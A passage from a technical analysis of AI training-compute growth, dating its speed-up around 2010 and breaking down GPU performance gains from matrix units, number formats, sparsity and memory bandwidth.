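Epoch AI summarized its 2024 results as growth of four to five times a year. The figure of 4.7 for notable models up to September 2025 comes from a regression on 428 models, although the headline figure on the same page is 4.4. The last row is the current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which gives an interval of four to six times a year and reports that compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated in 2025 that compute for frontier models had grown by 4.8 times a year since 2020.

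Comparing two models that each held the record for training compute gives a similar growth rate without a regression. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, released a little over five years later, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1,600-fold increase, or growth of 4.2 times a year.

Frontier growth slowed around 2018. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, looked at models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute and found that a trend with a slowdown fitted them far better than a straight line. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion using the ten largest models, but the result depends on whether the two largest AlphaGo programs are included. Growth after the slowdown is 4.2 times a year without them and 3.3 times with them. The number of models chosen hardly matters, since any cut-off between the top 5 and the top 20 gives growth of 5.2 to 5.4 times a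 year for the whole period.

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers in the early 2010s were using much less compute than they could have. They caught up quickly by using small but fast-growing groups of GPUs, until models beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters. This catch-up was a one-time gain spread over several years.

Language models are a clearer example of catching up with the frontier. They started well below it, and compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, almost twice as fast as for frontier models in general. After the largest language models reached the frontier around 2020, growth among the top ten language models fell to about fivefold a year.

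The most recent part of the series is the least certain. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. At a growth rate of five times a year, the record would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, eight times Grok 4's figure. Companies may have trained such models without publishing enough to estimate their compute, or growth at the top may have slowed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article in Transformer, makes a slowdown plausible by reporting that companies did not have enough chips both to enlarge pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model, and to run their existing models and experiments.

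### Dating the break

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, with no visible jump in its level. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines before and after the change, once placing it at the start of 2010 and once at the start of 2012.

| | Break in 2010 | Break in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before, months | 21.3 (19 models) | 19.6 (26 models) |
| 95% interval | 16.2–31.3 | 15.6–25.0 |
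| Doubling time after, months | 5.6 (98 models) | 5.7 (91 models) |
| 95% interval | 5.0–6.2 | 4.9–6.7 |
| End of the earlier line, FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Start of the later line, FLOP | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

The growth rates are almost the same whether the break is placed in 2010 or 2012, so we cannot use them to date it. The gap between the two trend lines at the break is more informative. With a break in 2010, the later line starts at five times the level where the earlier one ends, and with a break in 2012, at about 33 times. The fivefold gap is small compared with the differences among models of the time, since those from 2010 and 2011 in Epoch AI's current list range from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

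We would expect a gap of roughly that size if growth had sped up in 2010 and someone split the data two years too late. Two years at the new rate multiply compute by about 20, while two years at the old rate only double it. This is mild evidence for 2010, but it doesn't rule out a real jump in 2012, because a tenfold jump could easily go unnoticed among models whose compute differs 150-fold.

Epoch AI chose 2010 as the date of the speed-up based on the history of the field, not by searching for the date that best fits the data. Its 2024 tests for breaks in the trend used only data from 2010 onwards, and it left open whether growth had sped up smoothly over many decades. The data include only 19 models from the first 58 years, or about one every three years, so a gradual speed-up would be hard to distinguish from a sudden one.

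Because there are few early models, it is uncertain when growth sped up, but not whether it did. The 95% intervals for the doubling time do not overlap, since the later period's longest value is 6.2 months and the earlier period's shortest is 16.2 months. On the fitted line, training compute grows about 7-billion-fold between 1952 and 2010, then 60-million-fold in the next 12 years. At the old rate, it would have grown about 110-fold in those 12 years.

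### Could the choice of models have produced the break?

Notable models are not a random sample of everything researchers trained. If this selection bias stays the same over time, it raises the whole trend line without changing the slope, but a changing bias would alter the slope. For example, if papers once became famous for a clever idea and later for the size of the model, compute would grow faster among notable models than among all models. Coverage has also changed. Epoch AI describes its data before 2010 as "quite sparse", with 215 models compared with 3,306 afterwards, and it took the early ones from textbooks and reviews instead of searching systematically.

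The selection of notable models is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the speed-up. Growth in training compute rose from 1.5 to 4.3 times a year, a ratio of 2.9, which compounds to a factor of about 300,000 over 12 years. If selection alone had caused the speed-up, the training compute of notable models relative to typical ones would have had to increase about 300,000 times between 2010 and 2022.

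Models that set a new record for compute provide another check, because adding any number of small models to the list would not change them. Epoch AI found these doubling times:

| Period | Record-setting models | Doubling time, months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 | 14.4–30.4 |
| 2009–2016 | 7 | 7.2 | 3.1–11.9 |

The doubling time for 2016 to 2022 is 7.5 months if the two largest AlphaGo programs are excluded. If they are included, it is 8.5 months in the paper's table but about a year in its text. The samples are tiny, and Epoch AI warns that a few expensive projects can dominate them. Even so, the intervals for the doubling time before and after 2009 do not overlap.

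Training compute grew rapidly within most fields, which suggests that the overall speed-up didn't come from researchers moving between fields, for instance from small vision models to large language models. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months for 25 vision models, every 4.8 months for 36 language models and every 6.8 months for 19 models in other fields such as speech and robotics. Only the 13 game-playing systems show no consistent trend.

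### What the dates show about the cause

The only explanatory variable in these regressions is the publication date. They can show roughly when growth changed and by how much, but they can't separate the effect of the switch to GPUs from that of other changes in the same years, such as the arrival of ImageNet, better training methods and interest from large companies.

A one-time gain from the switch to GPUs cannot explain why training compute kept growing at a similar rate after most researchers had switched. The doubling time was 5.3 months for the 20 models between 2010 and 2016, and 5.9 months (95% interval 4.4 to 7.9) for the 60 regular-scale models between 2016 and 2022.

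Even at the time of the break, developers could also reach high compute by using many CPUs. In Epoch AI's current list, a network that Google trained on 16,000 CPU cores used the most training compute of any 2012 model, at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlexNet, trained on two GPUs, comes third at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, just behind a GPU-trained network from Schmidhuber's laboratory. Google's network lies as far above the old trend as AlexNet does, because Google used so many processors.

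## How much of the faster growth the switch to GPUs explains by itself

Switching from CPUs to GPUs can explain most of the faster growth in training compute between 2010 and 2014, but only about a quarter of it between 2010 and 2022. These estimates treat the switch as a one-time gain, which is right only if GPUs did not improve much faster than CPUs after researchers adopted them.

### Whether GPUs improved faster than CPUs

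*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers the specifications of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. GPUs generally had about ten times the peak FP32 throughput of consumer CPUs, but the gap was narrowing as CPU designers added cores and new vector instructions. Intel's Xeon Platinum 9282, a server CPU, had more than half the peak FP32 throughput of Nvidia's V100, the fastest GPU in the comparison.

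*CPU, GPU and MIC Hardware Characteristics over Time* (Rupp) shows a similar pattern in high-end chips up to 2016. The GPU's lead was largest around 2009, at about 15-fold. By 2016, one GPU was only about six times as fast as one CPU, or three times as fast as a server with two CPUs. If GPUs doubled in speed every 2.3 years, CPUs must have doubled about every 1.6 years to narrow the gap that much. By this measure, CPUs improved faster than GPUs in the years when most researchers were switching to GPUs.

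Other estimates cover longer periods or take prices into account. Bergal's *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* divides CPU scores on Geekbench 5, a general performance test, by chip price, and also cites an older estimate of FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators, and an earlier Epoch AI study covers 470 GPUs with known prices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, analyses 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs. It uses the speed of the fastest circuits on each chip, which since 2017 have often been matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction.

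| Chips | Measure | Period | Doubling time, years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | FLOP/s per dollar | 1940–2008 | 2.3 | cited by Bergal |
| CPUs | Geekbench score per dollar | 2006–2020 | 4.7 | Bergal |
| GPUs | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| Accelerators | FP32 FLOP/s, no matrix units | 2010–2023 | 2.3 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP32 FLOP/s, with matrix units | 2007–2025 | 1.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
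| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP16 FLOP/s, with matrix units | 2007–2025 | 1.4 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP16 FLOP/s per dollar, with matrix units | 2007–2025 | 2.0 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

Without matrix units, GPUs improved about as fast as CPUs had for decades, which is close to Moore's law. That is slower than the old trend in training compute, a doubling every 21.3 months. A laboratory that bought one new GPU every few years and always trained for the same length of time would have fallen behind even the old trend.

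Bergal's figure for recent CPUs is much lower, at 16% a year, which would mean that GPUs improved faster than CPUs over the same period. But Geekbench measures general performance, not matrix multiplication, which benefits much more from wide vector instructions. Estimates for GPUs also differ. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that the price of FP32 throughput was falling tenfold about every 17 years, no faster than Bergal's rate for CPUs.

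Matrix units are the best evidence for a steeper GPU trend. In Epoch AI's list of chips, peak FP32 throughput without matrix units rose about 50-fold from the GTX 580 in 2010 to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra in 2025. With matrix units and 16-bit numbers, Blackwell Ultra's peak throughput is about 1,600 times the GTX 580's FP32 peak. Sun and colleagues left matrix units out of their comparison. Including them makes the V100 about 7.5 times as fast, which raises its lead over the Xeon from less than twofold to as much as 15-fold.

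Datasets of training compute count a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so the rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues better indicate how fast compute per chip could grow. But buyers paid more for much of the extra speed, since the launch prices of these GPUs doubled about every five years. The GPUs' FP16 throughput per dollar rose 41% a year, compared with 35% for CPUs before 2008. Over 12 years, that difference compounds to a factor of only 1.7, or somewhat more after correcting the GPU prices for inflation.

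Matrix units arrived after most researchers had switched to GPUs. There is no good evidence that GPUs were improving faster than CPUs at the arithmetic neural networks need during the years of the switch.

### The switch as a one-time gain

Suppose that training compute had kept doubling every 21.3 months and that the move to GPUs multiplied it once by 20, near the middle of the 10- to 50-fold speedups typical around 2010. By 2014, almost every team in the ImageNet challenge used GPUs, so we can spread the gain over the four years from 2010. Compute then grows as follows:

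old trend: 2^(48/21.3) ≈ 4.8×

old trend with the switch: 4.8 × 20 ≈ 95×, or 3.1× a year

measured trend: 2^(48/5.7) ≈ 340×, or 4.3× a year

The switch alone would have shortened the doubling time of training compute from 21.3 months to 7.3, not far from the measured 5.7. With the few models available from those years, the two shorter doubling times would be hard to tell apart.

The difference becomes clearer over longer periods. Between 2010 and 2016, the old trend and a 20-fold gain together give a doubling time of about 9.4 months. Epoch AI measured 5.3 months for that period, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 8.5. By 2022, the measured trend is far above the old one:

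2^(144/5.7) / 2^(144/21.3) ≈ 370,000

The causes of growth multiply, so we can compare their sizes on a logarithmic scale:

share explained by the switch = log 20 / log 370,000 ≈ 23%

Producing the whole difference would take a little over four successive 20-fold jumps. The table shows the same calculation for a 2.5-fold gain, the average over the 14 programs in the Intel study, and for a 70-fold gain, about the most a researcher with plain single-core code could expect.

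| One-time gain | Growth per year, 2010–2014 | Share of the faster growth, 2010–2014 | Share of the faster growth, 2010–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.9× | 21% | 7% |
| 20× | 3.1× | 70% | 23% |
| 70× | 4.3× | 99% | 33% |

The switch can therefore explain much of the acceleration in the first few years, but only a minor part of the total. Even a 70-fold gain, which accounts for almost all of the faster growth up to 2014, leaves two thirds of the faster growth up to 2022 unexplained, because compute outgrew the old trend by a further factor of about 5,200 after 2014.

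Uncertainty about the growth rates affects the share of faster growth explained by the switch to GPUs less than uncertainty about the size of the gain does. A 20-fold gain would explain between 18% and 30% of the faster growth, using the ends of Epoch AI's 95% intervals for the doubling times before and after 2010.

The 20-fold gain includes improvements in software as well as hardware. The hardware gain alone, 4- to 16-fold, explains 11% to 22% of the faster growth up to 2022.

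The 20-fold gain from GPUs equals 7.7 years of growth in training compute at the old rate, or about two years at the new rate. If everything else had grown as it did, but on chips 20 times slower, developers would have reached each level of compute about two years later.

### If researchers had stayed with CPUs

These estimates assume that compute would have stayed on its old trend without GPUs, which is uncertain because CPU clock speeds had levelled off around 2004. Before 2010, training compute grew by a factor of 1.48 a year, while CPU throughput per dollar grew by a factor of 1.35. The remaining factor of about 1.1 a year must have come from things like larger budgets, longer runs and better use of the hardware.

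If this remainder had continued after 2010 but CPUs had improved by only 16% a year, as in Bergal's data, compute would have grown 1.27-fold a year. By 2022 it would have reached 18 times its 2010 level, compared with about 110 times on the old trend. GPUs that kept up the old pace would have gained another sixfold on CPUs over those 12 years. The total effect of the switch would then be about 120-fold, and it would account for 33% of the difference between actual growth and growth on CPUs, instead of 23%.

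That extra sixfold gain would only have kept compute from falling below the old trend, so it does not help explain why compute rose above it.

Assuming a slowdown this large is also probably too pessimistic for neural networks. The figure matches the forecast in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, which works out at 14% to 23% a year, but both are for general or mixed programs. Peak throughput is a better guide for neural networks because tuned matrix multiplication reached 92% of a CPU's peak in the Intel study. In Rupp's data, peak throughput rose quickly until at least 2016.

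Researchers could also have used more CPUs, as Google did in 2012. Four GPUs trained VGG, a 2014 image network, in 15 days at an average of 6.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Matching that rate would have taken about 100 i7-2600K CPUs at AlexNet's utilisation of 31%, or about 1,000 at the 3% that Google's cluster seems to have reached.

A large technology company could have paid for either in 2014, but few universities could have. Without GPUs, the largest training runs would probably still have grown faster than the old trend as companies spent more, but fewer laboratories could have kept up. However, GPU results helped attract some of that spending, and the 23% does not include this indirect effect.

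### Who switched when, and what they did with the speed

Some researchers had already switched before 2010, so the old trend may contain part of the gain. The trend line roughly follows the average of the logarithm of compute. If the share of notable models trained on GPUs rises from s₀ to s₁, a one-time gain of G therefore raises the line by a factor of

G^(s₁ − s₀)

If a fifth of models already used GPUs in 2010 and all of them did by 2014, a 20-fold gain from switching would raise the trend line for training compute only 11-fold. The switch would then explain 19% of the faster growth up to 2022.

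Among ImageNet teams, 15% used GPUs in 2012 and 95% did in 2014. If the share of notable models trained on GPUs was the same in those years, and zero in 2010, the same formula gives growth in compute of 1.9-fold a year until 2012 and 4.9-fold a year for the next two years. Epoch AI's data show no such jump in growth around 2012, though they are too sparse to rule one out. The developers of notable models may also have switched earlier than the typical ImageNet team.

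A faster chip increases training compute by less if researchers also shorten their runs, as some did. Suppose a laboratory replaced three-week runs on a CPU, like those Steinkraus and colleagues wanted to shorten, with runs of five and a half days, as long as AlexNet's, on a GPU 20 times as fast. Its training compute would have increased only about fivefold. If that had been typical, the switch would explain about 13% of the faster growth up to 2022.

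## Transistors, chip design and number formats in the gains per chip since 2012

Laboratories could switch from CPUs to GPUs only once, but GPUs kept getting faster. Between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's best data-centre GPU became about 250 times as fast at the arithmetic used in training, while its transistor count rose 11-fold. Most of the difference came from matrix units and shorter number formats.

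The table compares five of these GPUs. The K20X figures come from Nvidia's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator*, TechPowerUp and the hardware site Techgage, and most of the P100 and V100 figures come from an Nvidia white paper (2017). The H100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet, Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* and a reference page by Lockwood. The B200 figures come from Wright's *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory* (2024), Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) and Epoch AI's list of chips, except for its power, which is a round figure for current AI chips from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

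| | K20X | P100 | V100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2012 | 2016 | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Transistors, billion | 7.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 80 | 208 |
| Chip area, mm² | 561 | 610 | 815 | 814 | two large chips |
| FP32, TFLOP/s | 3.9 | 10.6 | 15.7 | 67 | 62 |
| 16-bit, TFLOP/s | none | 21 | 125 | 989 | 2,200 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 250 | 732 | 900 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Power, watts | 235 | 300 | 300 | 700 | about 1,000 |

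### Matrix units

An ordinary GPU instruction makes each thread do one multiplication and one addition. The V100 also has matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each of them takes three 4 × 4 matrices and computes

D = A × B + C

Each of the 16 entries of D takes four multiplications and four additions, so one step covers 64 multiply-add pairs, or 128 operations. Programs build larger products by repeating the step on small blocks. The V100 has 640 matrix units, and each can do one step per clock cycle, which gives

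640 × 128 × 1.53 billion = 125 TFLOP/s

The chip's 5,120 ordinary FP32 units reach an eighth of that.

Matrix units save energy mainly because the chip handles fewer instructions. The overhead is about 30 picojoules for each of the instructions below, by Dally's figures, while the energy for the arithmetic varies:

| 16-bit instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead ÷ arithmetic | Total per operation, picojoules |
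|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 2,000% | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 500% | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiply-add | 128 | 110 | 27% | 1.1 |

Dally's own table lists the overhead for the matrix instruction as 22%. That is close to the overhead's share of the total energy (30 out of 140 picojoules), whereas the 2,000% and 500% figures are relative to the energy of the arithmetic alone. Either way, the matrix instruction uses about a 14th as much energy per operation as the simple instruction.

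Matrix units also read less data. If the chip carried out the 64 multiply-adds one at a time, each would read three numbers, or 192 in total. The matrix instruction reads only the 48 numbers in A, B and C, because it uses each entry of A and B four times.

Comparing the P100 and V100 is a good way to see how much matrix units add, since Nvidia released them about a year apart and they differ little in other ways. The V100 has the same power rating as the P100, a 3% higher clock speed and only 3% more transistors per square millimetre. The chip is a third larger, and its FP32 speed is about 1.5 times as high. With matrix units, its peak is almost 12 times the P100's FP32 speed, and density explains almost none of that increase.

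The gain in practice was somewhat smaller. In Nvidia's tests, large matrix multiplications ran just over nine times as fast on the V100 with 16-bit inputs as on the P100 in FP32. FP32 multiplications were up to 1.8 times as fast on the V100, so the matrix units and the shorter format together added about a factor of five.

### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A chip multiplies two numbers using a binary version of long multiplication. It combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other and adds up the results, so halving the number of digits in both cuts the work to a quarter.

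A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that holds its digits. The multiplier works on the fraction. FP32 has 24 binary digits, including one that the format does not store, and FP16 has 11. That makes 24 × 24 = 576 digit pairs for FP32 and 11 × 11 = 121 for FP16, a ratio of 4.8. Dally's figures for circuits in 45-nanometre technology show almost the same ratio in area:

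| | Multiplier area, µm² | Adder area, µm² | Energy per multiplication, picojoules | Energy per addition, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 7,700 | 4,184 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| FP16 | 1,640 | 1,360 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 8-bit integer | 282 | 36 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

An FP16 multiplier and adder together occupy a quarter of the area of the FP32 pair and use a third of the energy. Shorter numbers also use less memory and less bandwidth between memory and chip, but these savings are only proportional to the number of bits.

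Shorter number formats speed up real chips by less than the savings in multiplier area would allow. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput. The H100 follows it closely, with 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 TFLOP/s for 8-bit ones. A likely reason is that the wires and small memories that supply the arithmetic units carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so they can deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long.

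### How training copes with shorter numbers

Steinkraus and colleagues had found even 24-bit numbers too imprecise for training, and FP16 is far less precise. Just above 1, FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, no matter how many times the program repeats the update.

Mixed-precision training uses 16-bit numbers only where rounding does little harm. The program stores the weights in FP32 and makes a 16-bit copy for the matrix multiplications of the forward and backward passes. It then applies the updates to the FP32 weights, where small changes can accumulate instead of being lost to rounding. The extra steps add little time because almost all the arithmetic is in the multiplications.

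The sums inside a matrix multiplication also need more precision than the inputs. If a chip added up thousands of ones in FP16, the total would stick at 2,048, because the next value FP16 can represent is 2,050. Nvidia's matrix units therefore keep the full product of two 16-bit numbers and can add up these products in FP32.

Very small gradients cause another problem, because FP16 has no positive values below about 0.00000006 and smaller gradients can become zero. Programs avoid this by multiplying the error by a constant such as 1,024 before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and then dividing the gradients by that constant before the weight update. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google developed, usually makes this scaling unnecessary because it has as many exponent bits as FP32, and so about the same range. It is less precise than FP16.

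With 8-bit numbers, a single scale for the whole network no longer works well. Nvidia's H100 white paper describes the Transformer Engine, a combination of hardware and software that chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations in each layer and rescales the numbers to fit.

Blackwell chips such as the B200 also support NVFP4, a 4-bit format with 16 bit patterns. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) explained how Nvidia made the format usable. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. The scale can cut off the rare extreme values in a group so that the available values are closer together where most of the numbers lie. Dally said that four bits then come close to the accuracy of six.

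### Structured sparsity

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can remove them with little loss of accuracy. Dally and a colleague, Song Han, showed in 2015 that most of a network's connections can be removed. Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to use this to make chips faster, because hardware handles regular calculations best and the remaining weights were scattered irregularly.

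Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern, with two in every group of four neighbouring weights. The chip stores the other two weights and their positions, and multiplies them only by the matching inputs. This halves the number of multiplications and makes the calculation up to twice as fast.

Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications in its sparse speeds as if the chip had done them. An H100 that does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a sparse speed of 3,958 trillion. The doubling is a real gain for users whose networks work well with the required pattern of zeros, but it adds no arithmetic, so it shouldn't count towards training compute. It is also much harder to use in training, because weights that are near zero early on may become important later, and the backward pass multiplies matrices whose zeros do not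 follow the pattern.

### Google's TPU

Google built the same kind of arithmetic into its own chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). The first version, from 2015, only ran trained networks, and the second, from 2017, could also train them.

The TPU's matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one weight. In each clock cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by an input from the cell on its left, adds the product to a partial sum from the cell above, and passes the input right and the new sum down. Finished sums leave the grid at the bottom. The array is called systolic because data moves through it in a regular rhythm, like a heartbeat.

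An array of 128 × 128 cells, the size used in the second TPU, does 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle but takes in only 128 new inputs, each of which passes through 128 cells. The chip doesn't have to fetch an instruction or write an intermediate result to memory for each multiplication. But small layers leave cells idle. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs would use only 61% of them.

In Epoch AI's list, the second TPU reaches 45 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 3 TFLOP/s with FP32. Nvidia's V100, released a month later, was almost three times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Both lines then doubled in speed roughly every 1.6 years. The sixth-generation TPU of May 2024 is about 20 times as fast as the second, and the B200 of March 2024 is about 18 times as fast as the V100. The large gain came from having a matrix unit, and the choice between a big systolic array and many small tensor cores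 seems to have mattered less.

### Stacked memory

Faster arithmetic is useful only if memory can supply data fast enough. The P100 was the first GPU with HBM2, a type of high-bandwidth memory made of stacks of chips mounted next to the processor in the same package. The short distance allows many more connections, so the P100 and V100 move 4,096 bits at a time, compared with 384 for the K20X.

Bandwidth still grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed. From the K20X to the H100, bandwidth rose 13-fold while the fastest arithmetic speed for training rose 250-fold. The ridge point of the roofline model rose from 16 FLOP per byte on the K20X to 139 on the V100 and 295 on the H100.

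The earlier examples used a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. With a batch of 100, storing its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the arithmetic intensity of the forward pass from 48 to 95 operations per byte. That intensity was more than enough for the GPUs of 2012, but it limits an H100 to 32% of its peak speed. The layer needs a batch of about 350 to reach that peak. Training can usually provide a batch this large because large language models process many thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) at once.

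When a finished language model serves a single user, memory bandwidth sets its speed. The model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight but uses it in only one multiplication, as Dally pointed out in 2026. From the K20X to the H100, bandwidth rose 13-fold, and 8-bit weights need a quarter as many bytes as 32-bit ones, which together allow a gain of about 54-fold. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight it reads for several of them. This brings the chip closer to its peak speed, but each user may wait longer for an answer.

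### Huang's law and Dally's breakdown

In 2023, Dally reported that Nvidia had raised the speed of a single GPU 1,000-fold in ten years. According to Merritt, IEEE Spectrum had named this kind of progress "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dally split the gain into four factors and later extended the account from the H100 to the B200. The longer version appears in the slides of a November 2024 talk and again in the 2026 talk in Singapore.

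| | K20X to H100, ten years | K20X to B200, twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two chips in one package | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Dally's total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The totals agree with the published speeds, but they compare different kinds of arithmetic. The chart is labelled 8-bit performance, yet the K20X's 3.94 trillion operations per second are in FP32, the H100's 4,000 trillion are in 8-bit numbers with sparsity, and the B200's 20,000 trillion are in 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's 16-bit speed for the B200 implies about 9,000 trillion in 4-bit numbers, so the 20,000 trillion must include sparsity too. The chart's figures are peak rates for inference (running a trained model), reported by the company that sells the chips.

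Wright's slides, also from Nvidia, give a second 1,000-fold figure, for the eight years up to Blackwell. That figure matches a comparison of the P100's 16-bit speed with Blackwell's sparse 4-bit speed. When both chips use 16-bit numbers without sparsity, the gain is about 100-fold.

Dally attributed a factor of only 2.5 to the manufacturing process, although the H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors as the K20X. He explained in 2026 that he had measured the contribution of the process by performance per watt. Since the end of Dennard scaling, new processes have shrunk transistors faster than they have made them more efficient, so the two figures can both be correct. Dally added that the spacing of a chip's metal wires had shrunk a little less than threefold between the 28- and 4-nanometre generations, although the numbers in their names differ by a factor of seven.

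The factor of 16 for number formats also corresponds to an energy saving. An FP32 multiply-add uses 4.6 picojoules, while an 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition uses 0.3 picojoules, about a 15th as much. The factor of 12.5 for complex instructions is close to the 14-fold energy saving calculated above.

But energy savings can only explain a chip's gain in speed per watt. The H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X, so its gain per watt is about 340-fold, while Dally's factors multiply to 1,000. Similarly, the 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, but their factors multiply to 2,400 even without the second chip, which adds speed but not efficiency. Dally's breakdown is therefore a good guide to which changes mattered, but it overstates how much the design changes increased speed because it leaves out the extra power.

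### The gain for training

A breakdown based on published speeds avoids this problem. It starts with FP32 speed, which rose 17-fold, from 3.94 TFLOP/s on the K20X to 67 TFLOP/s on the H100. Transistors per square millimetre rose from 12.6 million to 98 million, a factor of 7.8, and chip area rose by a factor of 1.45. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from more FP32 operations per second per transistor.

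That last factor combines a faster clock, which raises it, with fewer FP32 units per transistor, which lowers it. The H100's clock runs at 1.98 GHz, 2.7 times as fast as the K20X's 0.73 GHz. But the H100 has only 6.3 times as many FP32 units with 11.3 times as many transistors, since many of the new transistors went into matrix units and on-chip memory. The size of each change depends on the starting chip, because the K20X had many slow units while the GTX 580 had few fast ones, with a clock already at 1.54 GHz. The combined factor is almost the same from either chip, at 1.6 when measured from the GTX 580.

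The H100's matrix units run 7.4 times as fast as its FP32 units when they use TF32, a 19-bit format that stands in for FP32. Sixteen-bit numbers double that speed, and 8-bit numbers double it again.

| Change from K20X to H100 | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Chip area | 1.45 | 11.3 |
| FP32 speed per transistor | 1.5 | 17 |
| Matrix units, with TF32 | 7.4 | 126 |
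| 16-bit numbers | 2 | 251 |
| 8-bit numbers | 2 | 503 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1,006 |

The gain is about 250-fold for training with 16-bit numbers and up to 500-fold where training with 8-bit numbers is possible. The combined gain from matrix units and number formats is more certain than the share due to each, because TF32 has as few significant digits as FP16 and so already benefits from small multipliers. The H100 has no matrix units for full FP32 that would allow a cleaner comparison.

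If Nvidia had only added transistors to the K20X, 11.3 times as many would have made it at most 11.3 times as fast at the same clock speed. Faster clocks, matrix units and shorter number formats increased training speed a further 22-fold.

Accounting for power strengthens the case for design. Even with Dally's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from the process, a K20X enlarged this way would have needed over 1,000 watts. Within the H100's 700 watts, it could have been only about 7.5 times as fast as the original, leaving a factor of 34 to come from other changes. On a logarithmic scale, changes other than more and better transistors therefore account for 56% to 64% of the gain in training speed. For inference with sparse 8-bit numbers, they account for 65% to 71%, but only in work that can use the chip's full arithmetic rate.

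Denser transistors were still necessary. They let Nvidia add matrix units and larger on-chip memories while also increasing the number of ordinary units sixfold.

Peak speeds don't show how well software uses the chip. MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by an industry body, measures how long systems take to train particular networks. According to Dally's 2023 slides, better software alone made training on A100s up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years, and H100s were up to 6.7 times as fast as A100s had been in their first results. If both maximums come from the same network, an H100 trained it 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with current software, which is somewhat less than the 3.2-fold difference in their 16-bit peak speeds. Nvidia had predicted in a white paper that H100s would train large language models up to nine times as fast as A100s.

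### Blackwell and later chips

The B200 is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but has 2.6 times as many transistors, so its speed per transistor is slightly lower. Nvidia got the extra transistors mostly by joining two chips, each about as large as manufacturing equipment allows. Epoch AI puts that limit at 858 mm², which means that transistor density rose by at least 23%. For 16-bit training, the gain therefore came from more silicon and a modest rise in density, not from a better design.

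FP32 speed fell slightly, from 67 TFLOP/s on the H100 to 62 on the B200, as Nvidia devoted more of the chip to matrix arithmetic. 16-bit matrix speed was 8 times FP32 speed on the V100, about 15 times on the H100 and 35 times on the B200.

4-bit numbers account for a factor of two in the fivefold gain in Dally's measure from the H100 to the B200. When a user generates text one token at a time, memory bandwidth again limits the speed. The B200 has 32 times the bandwidth of the K20X, and its 4.5-bit numbers take up about a seventh of the space of FP32 numbers, so the possible gain is about 230-fold instead of 5,000-fold.

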